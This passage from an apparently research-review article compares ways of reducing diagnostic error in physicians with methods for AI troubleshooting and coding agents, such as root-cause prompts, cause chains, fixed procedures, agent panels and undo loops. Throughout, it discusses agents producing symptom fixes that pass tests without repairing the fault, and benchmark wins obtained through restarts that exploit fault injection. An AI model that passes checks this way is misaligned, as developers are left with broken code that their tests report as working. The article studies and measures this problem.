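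*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to general practitioners, again with simulated groups. In both studies, the physicians gave their diagnoses independently. An ordinary second opinion could help less, because a colleague who hears the first diagnosis before examining the patient may just agree with it.

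### Feedback on how patients fared

Physicians who never learn that a diagnosis was wrong can't correct the knowledge or habit that led to it. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* reports that experts have called for systematic feedback on diagnostic performance, but that physicians have few incentives to use it.

*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* found some evidence that immediate feedback improves accuracy on test cases. In a hospital, feedback may arrive weeks later, and it can be misleading because a patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis.

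The largest effect of any intervention here comes from primary care, where *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reports a 77% reduction in diagnostic errors with a continuing education programme between neurosurgeons and other physicians. The programme also introduced a standard questionnaire, so we can't attribute the reduction to contact with the neurosurgeons alone. The result also comes from a single study in a narrow field.

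Evidence from other clinical settings is scarce. *Diagnostic Reboot*, which proposes a reasoning tool for hospital physicians, notes the lack of real-world data, especially on inpatients. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* (2025) reviewed research on 38 biases and shortcuts in surgery, but found only one study that had successfully put a debiasing strategy into practice.

### Does knowledge work better than warnings?

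Physicians generally seem to benefit more from information about the diseases in question than from warnings about their own thinking. The experiment by Kämmer and colleagues is the most direct evidence, because it tested both. Asking students to consider alternatives raised accuracy by 4 points, which could be chance. Asking them to do so and also naming the correct alternative raised it by 26 points. Norman's 2016 review similarly concluded that reorganising physicians' knowledge has small but consistent benefits.

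But this comparison gives teaching knowledge an unfair advantage. A list that contains the right answer is a strong hint, and Mamede and colleagues tested residents on the same type of disease they had just studied. Sherbino and colleagues' students had the harder task of applying general advice to a new case weeks later. A fairer trial would teach one group about biases and another about a few diseases, then test both on a broad sample of cases, mostly of diseases neither group had studied.

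The trials that found no benefit were also too small to rule out a modest one, though they are much stronger evidence against a large one. A trial needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. Sherbino and colleagues studied 191 students in total, Lambe and colleagues studied 186, and O'Sullivan and Schofield studied 76 participants.

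Structured reflection often helps even though it adds no medical knowledge, so the contrast between knowledge and warnings doesn't fully explain what works. Reflection probably helps when physicians have relevant knowledge that they didn't use the first time, and the evidence in the case reminds them of it. This would explain why rereading a case helped the physicians in *Think Twice*, while the students in Lambe and colleagues' study thought of the right diagnosis and still rejected it. The explanation is tentative because the 2022 meta-analysis found no factor that distinguished the more helpful tools from the less helpful ones.

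### When a second look makes things worse

Reconsidering a diagnosis takes time and can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the study by Lambe and colleagues, students changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, correcting a wrong diagnosis in 30 and abandoning a right one in 40.

Whether a second look helps on balance depends on how often the first diagnosis is right. Let a be that share, r the share of wrong diagnoses that a second look corrects, and s the share of right diagnoses that it spoils. Then

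change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

Suppose a second look corrects 20% of wrong diagnoses and changes 5% of right ones to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases as hard as those in *Think Twice*, where 22% of first diagnoses were right, it would correct 156 diagnoses and introduce 11 errors. In 1,000 ordinary inpatients, 85% of whom have the right diagnosis, it would correct 30 and introduce about 43 errors.

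The 85% is roughly the share of patients without a diagnostic error in the Swiss study by Marx and colleagues. At that level, a second look reduces the number of errors only if its chance of correcting a wrong diagnosis is more than 5.7 times its chance of spoiling a right one (0.85 / 0.15). This counts all errors equally, although missing a fatal infection is far worse than briefly suspecting one. Still, the calculation suggests that physicians should save structured reflection for difficult cases, or for patients who don't respond to treatment as expected. Confidence is a less reliable guide to which cases need it, because students in the study by Kämmer and colleagues became more confident even when their checklist lacked the right diagnosis.

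## What helps agents reach the cause

Researchers have tried many of the same kinds of help on troubleshooting agents as on physicians, but they usually measure only whether the agent names the right component or passes the tests. These scores can improve without symptom fixes becoming less common, for example when an agent that used to fail outright now submits a symptom fix that passes.

### Forbidding edits until the agent names the cause

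Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, wrote eight sets of instructions for a coding agent. One, titled "Fix the disease, never the symptom", forbids any edit until the agent can name the cause and explain every step from it to the symptom. The agent has to reproduce the failure, trace it back to the first line where something goes wrong, and predict which other inputs should fail. If the prediction is wrong, the agent needs a new hypothesis. It may not swallow exceptions, force a bad value into range, or write a special case for the reported input. Another set requires a failing test first, another requires wide reading before any edit, and a control has no special method.

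The agent, which ran on an openly available Qwen model, attempted the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified under each set of instructions. It resolved 305 issues (61%) in at least one of its eight runs. Mohsin and colleagues don't give a separate score for each set, so we can't tell whether the root-cause prompt did better than the others, or even the control. A team couldn't reach 61% in practice, because it would need the hidden tests to pick the successful run for each issue.

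The combined figure suggests that varied instructions help. When the same model made eight attempts without them, at least one was correct on about 48% of the same issues, although the two sets of runs had different budgets.

The closest evidence on the root-cause prompt comes from a test in which the agent, after submitting a patch, was told to assume the patch was wrong and to reject any edit that only hid a symptom. With up to three of these audits, the agent resolved 184 of the 500 issues, compared with 189 for a single attempt without audits. The difference could easily be chance, but the audited runs took more than four times as many steps. In roughly four out of five audits, the agent changed no code.

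This is similar to the trial of the SLOW checklist, in which participants who had to question their diagnoses solved no more cases than the others. But an audit comes after the agent has settled on an answer. The root-cause prompt applies before the first edit and requires a prediction that can fail, so it is more like structured reflection, which helps physicians a little. Scoring the prompt against the control would be easy, but finding out whether it reduces symptom fixes would also require experts to label the patches that pass.

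### Diagnoses supplied in advance

An agent can also receive a diagnosis before it starts. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) describes FORECAST, a program that diagnoses bugs without a language model. It records which branches the code takes, how values compare and which functions call each other in a failing test and in passing ones, then looks for observations that distinguish the failing runs. It adds up to ten of these to the agent's bug report, in the order they occur. The researchers call this list a cause chain, but they don't check that one item causes the next.

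FORECAST scores each observation with a standard measure of correlation:

score = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (a + c) × (b + d) × (c + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of failing and passing runs in which the observation holds, and c and d are the numbers in which it doesn't. FORECAST can count a run twice if it calls the same function repeatedly. Suppose there are two failing and eight passing runs. An observation that holds in one failing run and no passing runs scores 8/12, or 0.67. If it also holds in one passing run, the score falls to 6/16, or 0.38. FORECAST normally drops observations that score below 0.6.

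When there is only one failing test, as is typical here, any condition that holds in that run and in no passing run scores a perfect 1, even if it is unrelated to the fault. The strongest item in the chain scored 1 for 274 of the study's 300 bugs.

The 300 bugs came from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. With Claude Haiku 4.5, five repair agents together resolved 48.5% of the bugs without the chains and 70.9% with them. With Qwen3.5, the chains raised the same agents' share from 31.2% to 56.1%. Smytzek and colleagues then changed what two of the agents received, again using Qwen3.5. These were mini-SWE-agent, which never saw the developers' tests, and RepairAgent, which could run them.

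| Added to the bug report | Resolved by mini-SWE-agent | Resolved by RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118 | 52 |
| The cause chain | 198 | 173 |
| The chain of another bug in the same project | 119 | 54 |
| The same items in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the places in the code that the chain names | 125 | 66 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | |
| The cause chain and the test output | 234 | |

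(The first two rows are averages of three runs. The researchers left out the last two tests for RepairAgent because it already had the developers' tests.)

The chains probably don't help mainly by telling the agent where the fault is. The researchers inspected the chains for 100 bugs that agents had resolved with this help, and only 28 contained an item on the way to the fault. Another 18 listed the right file but the wrong part of it, and the remaining 54 listed nothing near the fault. This sample is weak evidence by itself, since the agents had also resolved 56 of the 100 bugs without a chain. The figures for all 300 bugs are more convincing. The share of resolved bugs rose by 24 percentage points with Haiku and 27 with Qwen when the chain listed a file that the developers had changed, and by 21 and 23 points when it didn't. If the chains worked mainly by pointing at the fault, the second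 group should have gained much less.

Smytzek and colleagues think the chain helps by describing how the failing run differs from the others. In their example, a calculator program adds when it should subtract. The chain shows that a failing run evaluated a subtraction inside a multiplication and that no passing run did. This gives the agent a reason to open the code for subtraction, even though the chain never identifies the faulty line.

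The chain may also reveal which code the grading tests exercise to agents that can't see those tests, because FORECAST computes it from the same developers' tests that decide whether a patch counts as a success. This can't explain all of the improvement, since RepairAgent could already run the tests and gained the most, and the test output alone gave mini-SWE-agent only 40% of the improvement. The researchers also can't rule out that the chain helps a model recall a published fix from its training data.

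Some of the gain came from agents submitting patches more often. Using Haiku, RepairAgent, which submits only patches that pass its tests, submitted 270 patches with the chain, up from 133 without it. But mini-SWE-agent, also using Haiku, resolved 33 more bugs with the chain even though it submitted fewer patches (293 instead of 299).

The medical result on checklists applies only partly to these agents. A list of possible diagnoses helped students when it contained the right one, but the agents improved even when the cause chain included nothing near the fault. A cause chain is more like a set of test results than a list of diseases. An unrelated chain did no detectable harm, but nobody has tested a chain that fits the bug and points to the wrong cause. The experiments with distractors and insistent patients suggest that such a chain would do more harm.

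### Fixed procedures and free investigation

Many companies keep written procedures for common incidents, and some research systems build such procedures into the program that controls the agent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five published systems, all of which set part of the investigation in advance, with three simpler setups. Every system and setup had to name the faulty component in each of 90 incidents from eight public datasets.

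| Method | How it investigates | First answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model writes its own commands and analysis code | 77% |
| SQL agent | The model writes its own database queries | 73% |
| Single call | The model reads a prepared summary and answers | 65% |
| Flow-of-Action | Follows written procedures | 53% |
| RCAgent | A main agent works with expert agents | 49% |
| RCA-Agent | One agent plans and another runs the code | 43% |
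| DecompRCA | A program selects candidates and the model ranks them | 29% |
| mABC | Agents with fixed roles follow the chain of calls and vote | 16% |

(These are averages over three mid-tier models, or two for Codex and mABC. The best statistical method, which uses no language model, scored 39%.)

In one incident, an online shop's inventory service had lost the link to its pods, so the shopping cart's requests to it failed. The inventory service reported no errors because no requests reached it. The cart reported many, and the line "Connection refused" appeared 609 times in its log during the fault, up from 43 before. Codex and the SQL agent found this line and correctly blamed the inventory service. Flow-of-Action blamed the cart, a mistake that Riddell and colleagues call confused provenance. It had chosen a general procedure with no step for reading logs, so it missed the evidence that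 could have corrected the mistake.

The comparison puts Flow-of-Action at a disadvantage. In its original design, the alert includes the type of fault, which the system uses to choose a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have revealed part of the answer. They also had to rebuild three of the five published systems from their descriptions.

It is also unclear whether the procedures caused the lower scores. The program dictates about half of the model calls in Flow-of-Action and 29% in RCA-Agent, yet Flow-of-Action was more accurate. The single-call setup, in which fixed rules choose everything the model reads, beat all five published systems. Bi and colleagues point out that a direct test would remove the procedure from one system and leave the rest unchanged.

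Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* that results also depend on the benchmark. RCA-Agent's developers built it for the OpenRCA benchmark, where it beat a general coding agent with two of the four models tested. On a second benchmark, it was right in 5% of cases, while the general agents were right in 38%.

As in the checklist experiment, the benefit of a procedure seems to depend on how well it fits the case. But the students in that experiment could think of a disease that wasn't on their list, whereas an agent that has to follow a procedure can't add a step for reading logs. Bi and colleagues suggest offering procedures as optional advice instead.

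Huang and colleagues built a similar system, OpsHarness, which gives a general agent notes about the service it is investigating. It compares successful and failed investigations, drafts short rules from them, and keeps a rule only after checking that it doesn't make other diagnoses worse. Averaged over four models, the notes and tools raised the share of correct diagnoses from 36.1% to 59.0%.

One failure without the notes shows what such a rule might contain. An agent blamed a slow service on the machine with the largest jump in network errors, although the error count on that system always fluctuates under load. The real cause was a program whose processor use had risen from almost nothing, a much smaller change in absolute terms. An engineer who knew the system would have given more weight to the rise in processor use.

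The improvement resembles that of the Brazilian residents who studied which findings separate similar diseases and then resisted a misleading case. It has the same limitation, because OpsHarness learns about the same system it is later used on. OpsHarness also needs reliable feedback, because the agent will learn to repeat symptom fixes if a company's old tickets record them as repairs.

More reasoning time made much less difference. When Bi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of two models, scores rose by two to four points, while investigations took 1.5 to 4 times as long. This fits the Canadian trial, in which residents who took 30% longer were no more accurate. Switching from the weaker model to the stronger one raised scores by 14 to 18 points, even though the stronger model examined fewer components. The stronger model was presumably better at choosing what to look for, although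 it may also reason better from the same evidence.

### Several analysts, one model

Groups of physicians diagnose better than individuals when the members work independently. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tried something similar with agents that investigate failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Each agent works in a separate session and takes its own approach. One builds a fault tree, which starts from the symptom and branches into the combinations of conditions that could produce it. A second uses Five Whys, asking why the symptom occurred, then why that happened, and so on, and also compares where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't. A third traces the code, and a fourth looks for recent changes that could have introduced the fault.

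If the person who wrote the ticket suggested a cause, a fifth agent looks for evidence for and against it. The others never see the suggestion. The system then merges similar hypotheses and ranks them, partly by how many agents proposed each one.

Seegers and colleagues tested a group of agents on 12 past incidents. The group included the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in ten cases, compared with eight for a single agent that used the same model and tools. A difference of two cases could easily be chance. The group cost a median of $8.69 per incident and the single agent $0.94, so a company could run the single agent about nine times for the same price. The study did not test how well that would work, or test Five Whys separately.

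Keeping the reporter's theory from most of the agents seems to have helped in at least one case. A truck was supposed to stop at a forbidden drop-off, but in some runs it drove onto the edge. The software searches for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched the search off. The reporter had noticed the speeding and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses were about braking or speed control. In the group, the agent with the fault tree hadn't seen the reporter's theory, and it found the real cause.

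But the system ranked this hypothesis third because no other agent had proposed it. Counting agreement as evidence works only if the agents make different mistakes, and all of these agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

Suppose each of three agents has a 50% chance of naming the true cause and a 20% chance of naming one particular wrong cause, such as the component that reports the error. If their mistakes are independent, all three name the true cause in 12.5% of incidents and that wrong cause in 0.8%, so when they agree on one of the two, they are right about 94% of the time. If whatever misleads one agent misleads all of them, they agree on the true cause in 50% of incidents and on the wrong one in 20%. They are then right about 71% of the time when they agree on one of the two, the same as a single agent that names one of them.

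Agents that share a model are probably somewhere in between. Mehta found that repeated runs of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. The truck agents also start from the same prepared incident timeline, so a missing message can mislead all of them. Their different methods should reduce the overlap in their failures, as the eight sets of instructions apparently did for the coding agent.

Two engineers who knew the actual fixes also rated the system's top three hypotheses. The first accepted at least one hypothesis in nine of the 12 cases, and the second in only four. The top-ranked hypothesis was acceptable to the first engineer in seven of those nine cases, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order, and to the second in two of four, which is no better than chance. So it isn't clear that the ranking, which gives credit for agreement, puts the right explanation first. A panel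 of agents built on different models would be more like a group of physicians.

### Acting, checking and undoing

An agent can also learn about the cause by changing something and watching what happens. STRATUS does this in a loop, carrying out a set of actions, reversing them if its severity score has risen, and trying something else if the problem remains.

Retrying greatly raised STRATUS's scores on AIOpsLab and ITBench, although most of the ITBench solutions were restarts that worked only because of how the benchmark injects faults. These results compare retrying with not retrying, so they don't show how much the undo step contributes. In experiments by Clark and colleagues, STRATUS often repaired a fault after a wrong diagnosis when it had time for several attempts, which also suggests that retries matter.

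Undoing failed changes should help because it limits the damage from a bad guess and keeps those changes from piling up. Suppose an agent raises a memory limit, enlarges a cache and rolls back a release, and the alert stops after the third change. If the first two are still in place, nobody can tell which change or combination stopped the alert. Some actions can't be undone, though, such as a restart that erases the evidence of a leak.

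Mohsin and colleagues tested a related check on code. The agent writes a test meant to reproduce the bug, then runs it with and without its patch. If the test passes both times, it doesn't reproduce the bug, so the patch scores zero and the agent looks elsewhere in the code. A search built around this check resolved 264 of the 500 issues, compared with 234 for eight ordinary attempts, and took about half as many steps. Most of the gain came from comparing the two runs, since the search resolved only 237 issues when the researchers left out the run without the patch.

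Trying more places in the code gave at most a small advantage over plain repeated attempts. Repeated attempts resolved 213 or 221 issues, depending on how the researchers ran them. An agent that planned several locations in advance resolved 210, and one that abandoned a location only after a test gave evidence against it resolved 225.

Neither loop distinguishes a repair from a symptom fix. Raising the alert limit on the leaking service lowers STRATUS's severity score, so the loop would keep the change. The SymPy patch that skipped the check for imaginary coordinates would pass Mohsin and colleagues' comparison, since the false error appears without the patch and disappears with it. Both methods show that a change affected the symptom. To learn whether the fault is gone, the agent also has to vary the trigger, for instance by creating a point with imaginary coordinates.

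### Which medical results carry over

The table compares the closest medical result with the result in agents. An empty cell means that nobody has reported a test.

| Intervention | Result in physicians | Result in agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the whole causal chain before acting | Small average gain from structured reasoning tools (0.20 standard deviations) | | |
| Warnings and self-checks | No gain in most trials | 184 of 500 issues resolved with audits, 189 without | Probably, since neither gained |
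| More time or reasoning | No gain from 30% more time | Gain of 2 to 4 points | Mostly |
| Hints about the case | 75% right if the list contained the diagnosis, 43% if not | Resolved bugs rose from 49 to 71% and from 31 to 56% | Partly, since agents also gained when the hint named nothing near the fault |
| Checklists and fixed procedures | Mixed, depending on whether the list fits the case | 16 to 53% right, against 65 to 77% in simpler setups | Partly, since fit seems to matter in both |
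| Lessons from similar cases | Accuracy of 0.40 instead of 0.24 after a misleading case | Correct diagnoses rose from 36 to 59% | Probably |
| Several diagnosticians | Right answer in the top three rose from 62.5% for individuals to 85.6% for groups of nine | Faulty file found in 10 of 12 cases instead of 8 | Unclear |
| Undo and retry | | 9 of 13 AIOpsLab problems solved instead of 2 | |
| Running the test with and without the fix | | 264 of 500 issues resolved instead of 237 | |

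The results on hints and on lessons from similar cases are more reliable than the audit result, because the gains were large and appeared with several models. The audit result comes from one fairly small model, and a stronger one might find more of its own mistakes.

### Fewer symptom fixes or just more fixes

Every agent result in the table measures whether the agent found the cause or passed a check. Only a few experiments measure whether an intervention makes a passing fix more likely to be a real repair. Kumushi, which ranks the evidence before editing, had a lower rate of symptom fixes than Codex, but the difference was not statistically significant.

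Smytzek and colleagues also checked 100 patches by hand. For the 56 bugs that agents had resolved both with and without a cause chain, one of the researchers compared each patch with the developers' own. The researcher judged that 48 patches made with the chain behaved correctly, as did 47 made without it. The chains helped agents resolve many more bugs, but this check showed no sign that they made a passing patch more likely to be correct. The researcher knew which patches had been made with a chain, and the sample is too small to reveal a modest improvement.

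If the share of wrong patches stays the same while the number of passing patches grows, a team ends up with more wrong patches. In the main experiment, mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 resolved 121 bugs without the chain and 196 with it. Of the patches checked by hand, 5 of 30 were wrong without the chain and 7 of 50 with it. Applied to all the resolved bugs, these rates imply roughly 27 wrong patches with the chain rather than 20. The team also gets about 68 more correct patches, which is probably a good trade if someone reviews them all.

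The most promising result comes from training a model to write better tests. Mohsin and colleagues had a program create faulty versions of each patch and rewarded the model when its test rejected them. After training, the model's tests rejected 74% of wrong patches from other AI systems, up from 62%. They also accepted 78% of correct alternatives, up from 60%. If 20% of an agent's patches were wrong, the share of accepted patches that were wrong would fall from 14% to 8%. The wrong patches included missed requirements as well as symptom fixes, so the effect on symptom fixes alone could be larger or smaller.
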